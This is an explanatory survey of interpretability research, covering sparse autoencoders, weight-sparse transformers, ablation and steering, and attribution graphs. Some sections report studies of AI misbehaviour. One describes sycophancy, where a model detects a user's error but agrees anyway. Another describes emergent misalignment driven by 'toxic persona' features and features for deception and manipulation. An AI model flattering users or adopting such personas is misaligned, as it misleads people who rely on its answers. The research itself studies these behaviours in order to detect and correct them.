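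The sparsity penalty and the size of the dictionary also lead to feature splitting, in which a concept that has one feature in a small dictionary has several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. A feature for plural nouns might become separate features for people, animals and objects. This could explain why Solinsky and Pakhomov found an apparent "plural" feature that mainly responded to words such as "children". Splitting also makes the number of nodes in a circuit depend partly on the size of the dictionary.

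In feature absorption, a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs. Suppose a model represents "begins with S" and "is the word *short*" as perpendicular directions $a$ and $b$ of length 1, so the word "short" produces $a + b$. An SAE could reconstruct this perfectly with two features, each with an activation of 1, or with a single feature pointing along $a + b$, with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The single feature incurs a lower penalty because its activation is less than the two features' total of 2. Training therefore favours a "short" feature that includes the initial letter, and the "begins with S" feature stays at zero on that word. A researcher who relied on the "begins with S" label would wrongly conclude that the model did not represent the letter.

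Researchers have also tested whether features help with practical tasks. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tried SAEs on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks and found that they did no better than ordinary logistic regression. When Shabalin and Piotrowski extended the comparison to eight transcoders, neurons did at least as well as the learned features in every model. These tests measure how well a few units detect a known property, which is not what SAEs are best suited for, but the results still count against the idea that a dictionary generally gives better access to what a model represents.

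Some evidence even suggests that the usual tests hardly depend on what an SAE has learned. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real activations while keeping part of each one fixed at, or close to, its random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 for editing facts, compared with 0.72. However, one version could still learn a great deal, because it let each feature's direction move up to 37 degrees from its starting point. That is far enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to the starting one, whereas two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

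### Training the model to be sparse

All these methods are meant to untangle a model after training. In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) changed the training instead. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron connects to just a few others, which leaves little room for a concept to be spread across many neurons.

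The researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest set of nodes that still performed well when every other node was fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

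The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP detects an opening quotation mark, whether single or double, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

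Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets. This happened in both the circuit and the full model. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they use a similar mechanism.

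Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable, and don't expect the method to produce frontier models. They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with small networks that translate between the two models' activations. Changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translating that change into the ordinary model's activations made the ordinary model much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect.

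The models may not always use these small circuits. Jacob Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, largely reproduced the size advantage on three English-language tasks, then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task in which the model was supposed to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, although the model had never learned to do it. Choosing the right pronoun, which the model had learned, took about 10 nodes.

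In another test, the circuit had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The names in the pruning examples always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by looking at the second name and choosing the other pronoun. Many of the circuits used this shortcut and failed completely when both names had the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of those prompts, so it must have been using another method. Drori blames the pruning method rather than sparse training. He also set the removed nodes to zero instead of their average values, which gave smaller circuits but, he suspects, less faithful ones.

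*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) tests sparse training by examining individual weights rather than looking for circuits. It uses a language model to briefly describe when a weight matters, then checks the description on new text from the full range of training data. This worked for 17% to 35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 5% to 9% in two ordinary ones.

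## Does removing or boosting features change behaviour as predicted?

Researchers can test a feature's label by changing the feature and watching the model's output. If a feature labelled "female pronouns" does stand for female pronouns, removing it should make the model ignore them and change little else. If the label is right, researchers can also use the feature to correct the model.

Ablation tests whether a feature is necessary for a behaviour, usually by setting the feature's activation to zero. Steering tests whether the feature is enough to produce the behaviour, by setting its activation to another level, such as three times its usual value.

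Boosting a feature can change a model's behaviour even when removing it does not. Suppose four features each add 1 to a score when a prompt is about medicine, and the model gives a medical answer whenever the score exceeds 2.5. Removing one feature lowers the score from 4 to 3, so the answer stays the same and the feature looks unnecessary. But on a prompt about cookery, where the score is 0, setting that feature to three times its usual value raises the score to 3 and produces a medical answer.

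In *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) also consider ablation a stronger test than steering of whether a small group of features captures a concept. They reason that steering a few features can change behaviour even when many others also represent the concept, whereas ablation removes the concept's influence completely only if researchers have found every feature that represents it.

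### A classifier that learned gender

Marks and colleagues tried ablation on a classifier that they had deliberately trained on misleading data. The task was to tell professors from nurses using short biographies, but the training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier could get every training example right by detecting gender alone. To find out what it had learned, they tested it on equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

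The classifier was a linear probe that read Pythia-70M's residual stream after the fifth of its six layers, averaged over all tokens. Their correction method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), has four steps:

1. Build a sparse feature circuit that explains the classifier's accuracy on the misleading training data. For Pythia, this circuit had 67 features.
2. Have a person inspect each feature and decide whether it is relevant to the task. Marks and colleagues judged 55 features irrelevant. Many of the circuit's features simply detected gendered pronouns or names. They kept features such as one for words related to nursing.
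3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the probe on the same misleading data with those features still at zero.

SHIFT never needs labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. The researchers also applied it to Gemma 2 2B, where they ablated 43 of the circuit's 46 features.

In the table, "gender" is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender. The ideal is 50%, because half the people in each profession are men. "Worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

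| Method | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Ablate random features | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
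| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| Ablate neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Ablate features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Train on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

Most impressively, the retrained probe did not go back to using gender, even though gender still predicted every label in the training data. This suggests that the ablation had removed most of the gender information the probe could use.

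The ablation also had a side effect, which the table shows only indirectly. For male professors and female nurses, gender and profession point to the same answer. Let $a$ be the classifier's accuracy on these people, who make up half the test set. For everyone else, each answer matches either the gender or the profession but never both, so

$$\text{profession accuracy} + \text{gender accuracy} = a + 50\%$$

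The ablation lowered $a$ from 99.3% to 92.5% in Pythia and from 99.6% to 77.5% in Gemma. Removing 43 features from Gemma therefore also removed much of what the classifier needed to recognise the profession. Retraining raised Gemma's $a$ to about 97%.

### How good were the comparisons?

Ablating the same number of random features changed almost nothing, but this is a weak control. In Pythia's residual stream SAEs, only 54 to 108 of the 32,768 features are active at each token on average. A random feature is usually already at zero, so ablating it does nothing. Random features as active as the chosen ones would have been a stricter control.

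Concept bottleneck probing, a stronger baseline, lets the classifier see only how similar a biography's activations are to those for 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure". In Gemma, it did much better than SHIFT without retraining, but not as well as SHIFT with retraining.

Marks and colleagues gave up on applying SHIFT to neurons because they couldn't tell what the neurons meant. Crowdworkers rated the features most important to this classifier 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability on average, compared with 36.0 for the neurons. The researchers instead used the balanced labels, which SHIFT never sees, to choose the neurons most involved in detecting gender. Ablating these still worked worse than SHIFT, because the same neurons helped to identify the profession. However, Arora and colleagues later found that this kind of neuron is at a disadvantage.

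The features that researchers chose by judgement worked about as well as those chosen using balanced labels. In Pythia, the 55 features chosen using labels gave the same profession accuracy as the researchers' choices, but a lower score for the worst group. In Gemma, the features chosen using labels gave slightly better results.

### Would deleting the pronouns have worked?

A 2025 forum post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, argues that the task was too easy. Of the 55 irrelevant features, 10 were in the embeddings, which represent individual tokens before any layer has processed them. Ablating only those 10 raised Pythia's profession accuracy to 85.6%. Ablating the other 45 instead raised it to 84%, but worst-group accuracy was only 58.5%.

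The post also describes a method that needs no SAEs. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the training biographies, then training a probe on layer 1, gave 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% for the worst group. This is about as good as SHIFT with retraining. With a probe on layer 4, the layer Marks and colleagues used, the same deletion gave only 86.5% accuracy.

One commenter on the post accepted the criticism but argued that the experiment did show that SHIFT works as intended, though not that it is better than simpler methods. SHIFT could have failed if the ablation had left enough gender information for the classifier to relearn the shortcut. The commenter also worried that SHIFT might have succeeded only because it amounted to deleting gendered words, in which case it would fail wherever word deletion fails. But word deletion requires knowing about a shortcut in advance, while a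 person who inspects the features for SHIFT might discover one that nobody had suspected, an advantage this comparison can't measure.

### Automating the test

The human judge makes SHIFT slow to repeat. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the person with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and turned SHIFT into a test of SAE quality. The score is the share of the possible improvement that ablation achieves:

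$$\text{score} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

Here $A$ is accuracy on the intended task, and $A_{\text{balanced}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on that task. With Pythia's figures from the table above, SHIFT without retraining would score $(88.5 - 61.9)/(93.0 - 61.9)$, or about 86%.

Newer SAEs made the task easier. In Pythia-70M, ablating features from one SAE that allows a fixed number of active features per input, in a single layer, raised profession accuracy from 59% to 90%. Accuracy reached 88% with older SAEs at the embeddings and throughout the first five layers.

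The biased probes for Gemma 2 2B relied mainly on profession, even though gender predicted the labels equally well. Karvonen and colleagues therefore reversed the test, removing profession features to improve gender classification. With the best SAE, this raised gender accuracy for architects and journalists from 69% to 94%. Marks and colleagues' Gemma classifier had relied on gender instead. Small training details, such as the number of examples per training step, can change which signal a probe learns.

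They also tested SHIFT on Amazon reviews, where a probe could confuse the type of product with the reviewer's opinion of it. Ablation improved these probes too. A short list of words is less likely to capture an opinion than to capture a person's gender, so this task may be a better test of whether SHIFT can do more than delete words.

Another of their tests measures side effects. They trained a separate probe for each of several classes, ablated the features most important to one probe, and checked whether the others stayed accurate. But without the language model's filter, even an SAE with random weights did fairly well. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because about 9,000 of its features were active at once. Success on a side-effect test therefore doesn't prove that the ablated features mean anything.

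*SAEBench* applied both tests to more than 200 SAEs, ablating between 5 and 500 features at a time. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, did best on both tests, though they reconstructed the model's activations slightly less accurately. But on several of the benchmark's tasks, simpler methods did better than SAEs.

### Turning China into Nigeria

A change in accuracy is a fairly coarse test when a classifier has only two possible answers. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether features could make Gemma 2 2B give a particular wrong answer.

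They began with prompts such as one asking for the capital of China. In each layer, they took the five most active features at each token, then linked features in neighbouring layers if their activations rose and fell together across the prompt (a correlation above 0.9). They discarded features that respond to more than 1% of ordinary text. The modules are the linked groups that remained.

The model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97% before the China module was ablated. Afterwards, the top answers were "Madrid", "Warsaw" and "Rome", which are still capitals, but of the wrong countries. Ablating the module for capitals instead left "China" and "Beijing" among the top answers, but the model no longer reliably named a capital.

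Researchers steered the model by ablating one module and boosting another. For example, replacing the China module with the Nigeria module made the model answer "English" when the prompt asked for China's language. The table shows how often steering produced the intended answer. In the table, "concept" means the country or word in the prompt, and "relation" means what the prompt asks about it.

| Task | Change the concept | Change the relation | Change both |
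|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The method failed on some relations. Steering almost never produced a verb's synonym, antonym or past tense when the prompt asked for something else about the verb. Deng and colleagues suggest that attention heads may handle such relations.

For comparison, they used only the feature whose ablation had the largest effect. On country facts, this succeeded 83% of the time for concepts, 83% for relations and 75% for both together. The module's other features therefore help, but a single feature produces most of the effect.

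Ablating verb modules had larger side effects than ablating country modules. After the researchers ablated country modules, the model still translated 93% of words correctly and made no mistakes with verbs. Ablating verb modules lowered its accuracy on country facts from 100% to 73%, and on translation from 100% to 64%.

The success rates are high partly because the researchers chose the modules by hand and, for countries, picked those whose ablation changed the answer in the expected way. But steering also worked on differently worded prompts, so they hadn't simply fitted the modules to one sentence. Unlike Marks and colleagues, they discarded the SAEs' errors, though the perfect scores on some unrelated tasks suggest that this did little damage.

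The features' automatic descriptions alone would have been a poor guide to these modules. In the modules from prompts about Spain, no feature's description contained the word "Spain".

### How large a change?

Steering results depend on how strongly researchers boost a feature. Deng and colleagues boosted each feature by a proportion of the highest activation they had seen, and tuned that proportion. A very large boost may produce activations that never occur in normal use, so its effect is weak evidence of what the feature usually does. Researchers can learn more by reporting the effect at several strengths, including some within the feature's normal range.

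Features for opposite concepts can also respond very differently to scaling. In *Micro-experiment*, a small forum study of Gemma 2 2B, multiplying a group of female-related features by −0.1, which is only slightly stronger than ablating them, switched the output from "woman" to "man". Multiplying the male-related features by −1 did not produce a female noun. The author suggests that the model treats people as male unless female features are active. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a similar asymmetry between plural and singular nouns. A researcher who tested only the male features might wrongly conclude that the model had no usable features for gender.

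### Do models notice the errors they agree with?

Language models often agree with a user's false belief, a tendency known as sycophancy. A model might do this because it fails to detect the mistake, or it might detect the mistake and agree anyway. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) argues for the second explanation, using evidence from attention heads rather than learned features.

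Pandey ranked attention heads by how much their output differed between prompts where the user was right and prompts where the user was wrong. A separate ranking was based on the difference between true and false statements, using different facts. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 208 heads, 13 of the top 15 were the same in both rankings. Chance would produce an overlap of about one.

Setting the shared heads to zero raised the rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%. Accuracy at judging isolated statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The heads therefore seem to carry a signal that a statement is wrong, which helps the model disagree with the user. Removing any large output might disrupt a model, so Pandey also ablated random heads with equally large outputs. This had a smaller effect than ablating the shared heads.

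This is good evidence that the heads help Gemma disagree. It is weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title, because the increase came from prompts on which the intact model had disagreed with the user. To show that the model also notices the error when it agrees, researchers need evidence from the 28% of prompts on which the intact model already agreed.

The check for side effects was also uninformative in one model, Qwen3 8B, which judged statements with 50% accuracy both before and after the ablation. Guessing would achieve the same accuracy on balanced true-or-false questions, so the check could not show whether the ablation had harmed the model's ability to judge them.

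In larger models, the shared heads were sufficient but not necessary for the behaviour. At 70 billion parameters, patching in their clean activations restored it, while patching random heads had almost no effect. But ablating the shared heads no longer had the expected effect, which Pandey attributes to redundancy. Removing a direction from the residual stream can remove the signal regardless of which heads wrote it. This still worked, raising sycophantic agreement by 27 percentage points in Llama 3.3 70B and from 10.5% to 100% in Gemma 2 27B.

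Many of the same attention heads were also important when models agreed with users about matters of opinion, but they wrote that information in an almost perpendicular direction. Ablating a whole head therefore removes both signals, while ablating a direction can remove just one.

### Emotions and personas

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes appears to react emotionally. They found internal representations of emotion concepts and explored what these might mean for behaviour relevant to alignment. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), suggests that such representations may arise because training pushes models to act like a character with human-like traits. A representation of an emotion doesn't imply that the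 model feels it, and only an intervention can establish its effect on behaviour.

Persona features have been a clearer test of steering. A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can begin to misbehave in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traces this to features that represent misaligned characters, especially one for a "toxic persona". Steering towards this feature increased misaligned behaviour, and steering away from it reduced it. The feature's activity also helped identify misaligned models, sometimes before their sampled answers revealed a problem. A little further fine-tuning on harmless data, even data unrelated to alignment, could reverse the misalignment.

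In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on bad examples strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for the model's identity as an assistant. Steering a single feature made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of cases, and returned misaligned models almost to their original rates of misbehaviour. Because 62% is the maximum, a typical feature may have a much smaller effect. If steering pushes a feature's activation below zero, it can also counteract contributions from other features, so a drop in misbehaviour doesn't prove that the misbehaviour depended on the suppressed feature.

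Both studies looked for features that change when a model becomes misaligned, so the features might be a result of the misalignment rather than its cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting persona directions before any misaligned model exists. It also argues that researchers must compare these directions with an equal number of random ones, as Elazar and colleagues did when they erased grammatical properties from BERT. Without that comparison, researchers can't tell whether an effect is specific to the persona or would follow from any disturbance of the same size.

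## What do attribution graphs add to feature circuits?

Steering can show that a feature influences the output, but not what made the feature active. Sparse feature circuits include connections between features, which Marks and colleagues estimate from gradients. An attribution graph is a newer kind of feature circuit that covers a single prompt. Its connection values are exact for a simplified copy of the model, which may work differently from the original.

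### Imitating an MLP

Suppose an SAE feature before an MLP represents Polish surnames, and patching shows that it helps activate another feature after the MLP. On a different prompt, English surnames might activate the later feature instead, or the Polish feature might have no effect on it. SAE features typically combine many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so the connection between two features depends on what else is active.

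Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, get around this by training a sparse network to imitate the MLP. This transcoder takes the MLP's input $x$ and predicts its output:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad TC(x) = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

The entries of $z$ are the feature activations. Training minimises $\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - TC(x)\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i$, so a transcoder differs from an SAE only in what it tries to reproduce. Each feature has an encoder vector $e$, which determines how strongly it responds to the input, and a decoder vector $d$, which it adds to the residual stream. An earlier feature $i$ therefore contributes directly to a later feature $j$ at the same token by

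$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every prompt. If $d_i = (2, 1)$ and $e_j = (0.5, -0.2)$, the dot product is 0.8, and an activation of 5 in the earlier feature adds 4 to the later feature's input.

Researchers can also take the dot product of an encoder vector with the embedding of each token in the vocabulary. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". From these tokens, researchers can infer that the feature probably detects surnames without looking at the text that activates it.

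Transcoders seem no harder to interpret than SAEs. In a blind comparison of 50 random features of each kind from Pythia 410M, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies transcoders to an image-generation model, found them about as accurate as SAEs, or slightly more accurate, with the same number of active features.

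### Features that write to many layers

Models often strengthen the same information over several layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph that used a separate transcoder for each layer had a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, merge such chains with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

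$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ contains the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat y^{\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The researchers trained all layers together, penalising reconstruction errors and active features.

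They did this for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The largest dictionary had 10 million features for the research model and 30 million for Haiku. With 10 million features, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for separate transcoders.

Replacing every MLP with the cross-layer transcoder produces a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of tests. The tests used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded those that are presumably easiest to match. Even so, the replacement is too inaccurate to stand in for the original, partly because errors in one layer affect all later layers.

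### Making the connections linear

Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt:

1. Run the original model and save its attention patterns, which are the weights that each head gives to each position. Also save the numbers by which the normalisation steps divide.
2. Replace the MLPs with transcoder features, but keep the saved attention patterns and divisors fixed.
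3. Add the difference between each MLP's real and predicted output as a constant error.

On that prompt, the local replacement model has exactly the same activations and output as the original. Its features also affect one another linearly. With a fixed attention pattern, a head only computes weighted sums, and with a fixed divisor, normalisation only divides by a constant. The features bypass the MLPs' nonlinear functions, so the only nonlinearity left is each feature's own threshold. The total input to a feature $t$, before its threshold, is therefore a simple sum over the earlier nodes $s$:

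$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}, \qquad A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

For two features, the weight is

$$w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\big)^{\top} J_{\ell\to t}\,W_{enc,t}$$

where $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the features' layers, and the matrix $J$ describes how the residual stream and the fixed attention heads carry a vector from the source to the target. Without attention, $J$ leaves the vector unchanged and the weight is again a dot product of decoder and encoder vectors, now summed over layers.

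Suppose a Dallas feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a Texas feature. The edge between them is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. If the other features add 1 and an error node subtracts 0.2, the Texas feature's total input is 2.3. Hanna and colleagues explain that one backward pass from the Texas feature gives the exact values of all its incoming edges.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide what to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. They then add up the strength of every path from a node to the output. A path with two edges of 0.5 and 0.4 has a strength of 0.2. If $A$ is the matrix of scaled edges, the total over all path lengths is

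$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by only 20%. The table shows this trade-off for a prompt that asks for an acronym. Completeness measures how much of the nodes' input comes from the tokens and features in the graph, rather than from errors or pruned nodes.

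| Pruning threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Researchers then label the features and group similar ones by hand. The published diagrams show these groups, so they are much simpler than the graphs and depend on the researchers' judgement.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes one of the prompts, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It might first identify the state as Texas, or it might have learned to associate Dallas directly with Austin.

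The graph contains two routes from Dallas to Austin. In the longer one, Dallas features activate Texas features, while features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas and capital-name features together activate features that promote "Austin". In the shorter one, direct edges connect Dallas features to Austin features.

The researchers tested the longer route by suppressing one group of features at a time in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas group, the Texas features weakened but the features that promote capitals hardly changed, and the model named other states' capitals. When they suppressed the group that promotes capitals, the model continued with something other than a capital.

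They also replaced the intermediate step, Texas, with California. They identified a group of California features by using the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas". When they suppressed the Texas group on the Dallas prompt and activated the California group, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain this answer, so the model must be able to use a representation of the state to find the capital. The experiment doesn't show how much the memorised link normally contributes. Replacing Texas with something other than a US state sometimes required stronger activations.

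The graph for a simpler fact, that Michael Jordan plays basketball, is consistent with Chughtai and colleagues' finding that separate contributions add up to an answer. In the 18-layer model, one route starts from the words "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, while another starts from the name and promotes basketball. Ameisen and colleagues found that suppressing the features at the start of either route greatly affected the answer but had less effect on the other route.

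### Why a model makes up an answer

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku replies that it can't find a record of him. Lindsey and colleagues traced this reply to a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activate this group, so the model seems to decline by default. Features for unfamiliar names also help activate it.

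On the Michael Jordan prompt, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group. Activating these features on the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport. Suppressing the known-answer features on the Jordan prompt sometimes made it reply with words such as "Hypothetical".

This may explain some invented answers. When the researchers asked the model for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one he didn't write. Several of the known-answer and known-person features were active, though less than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. Recognising the name may thus have activated the known-answer features, even though the model's answer was wrong.

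Lindsey and colleagues conclude, however, that they found only part of the mechanism. Activating the unfamiliar-name features didn't make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and many interventions required setting features far above their normal activations.

### Testing a graph on the original model

A model and its local replacement can give the same outputs by different methods, so an attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original model. An edge might be correct but much weaker than some effect the graph leaves out, or a path of several edges might not exist in the original model.

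To test a graph, researchers change a feature in the original model and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. Some of these predictions can't fail. Suppose feature A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes a token. Ameisen and colleagues change A's contribution up to a chosen layer, hold the MLP outputs there at the resulting values, and keep the attention patterns fixed. If B reads from the chosen layer, it changes by exactly the amount the graph predicts, because the same weights determine both. The useful evidence is therefore how C and the token respond.

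Researchers ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effects on later features and the influence the graphs predicted. But when they made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, the results diverged over successive layers. One layer later, the changes in activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Many layers later, the predicted size of the change could be badly wrong even when its direction was roughly right. A graph is therefore more reliable for showing which nearby features affect each other than for estimating how much a feature affects a distant one.

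Some choices in the case studies also favoured the method. The researchers often set features to negative multiples of their values instead of zero, and usually reported results from the layer where the intervention worked best. Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's answer as the most important evidence, and the Sacramento result is one such change.

### Graphs that miss the main step

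Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their case studies come from these successes. When a request for malware was written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, which represent computation that the graph's features don't capture, so they couldn't trace why the model refused.

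Graphs also show only active features by default. They can show why a "can't answer" feature is active, but not what keeps it inactive when the model answers confidently. Lindsey and colleagues compared prompts about Batkin and Jordan to find that part of the mechanism.

The most serious gap is that a graph shows what information an attention head moves but takes the head's attention pattern as given. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph has edges from the first "Sally" straight to the answer. It doesn't explain why the heads attended to that word, which is the interesting part of the computation.

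Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this by splitting attention scores into pairs of features. Before normalisation, a head's score for attending from position $q$ to position $k$ is $x_q^\top W_{QK}\,x_k$, where $x$ is the residual stream. If each vector is a sum of features with activations $f$ and directions $v$, then feature $i$ at position $q$ and feature $j$ at position $k$ contribute

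$$f_i\,f_j\;v_i^\top W_{QK}\,v_j$$

In the Aunt Sally example, one set of heads marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt by attending to the title before it. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the feature for such names from these heads' attention scores, the model predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally".

The new analysis also explained how the model answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The earlier graph showed only that the model answered "B" because "B" appeared in the prompt. The new analysis found "correct answer" features at the right option, which caused the attention heads that supply the answer to attend to that option.

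With this method, the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two transcoder features. Kamath and colleagues therefore went back to SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so effects through MLPs are no longer linear. Their scores also don't fully explain why a head attends more to one position than another, since positions compete for attention. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) instead look for the features behind attention by splitting the space in which a head compares positions into a few interpretable parts.

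### Graphs for open models

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, through the library that Hanna and colleagues describe. Researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, later published a joint report on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. They reproduced many of the original findings, though mostly on simpler behaviours in small models. Cross-layer transcoders worked better than separate transcoders for each layer, but not dramatically better.

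An attribution graph describes how a model computes a single sum, such as 57 + 39, not how it adds in general. Other research suggests that models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometry, whereas the graphs show many separate features for particular combinations of digits.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) is the largest study of feature circuits in open models so far. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" rather than "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest models always chose "a".

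The graphs contained features for the planned word. Ablating these features made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five helped models that had chosen wrongly, whereas multiplying random features did not. To test whether the word features promote the article directly, the researchers froze all other features. The effect became much weaker, which confirmed the prediction that the word features act partly through others, such as those that promote "a" or "an".

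Hanna and Ameisen found that longer plans were rarer. The Qwen3 models they studied often identified a rhyme ahead of time but seldom planned the line around it. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found that Claude 3.5 Haiku activates features for a rhyming word, such as "rabbit", before it starts the line that ends with that word.

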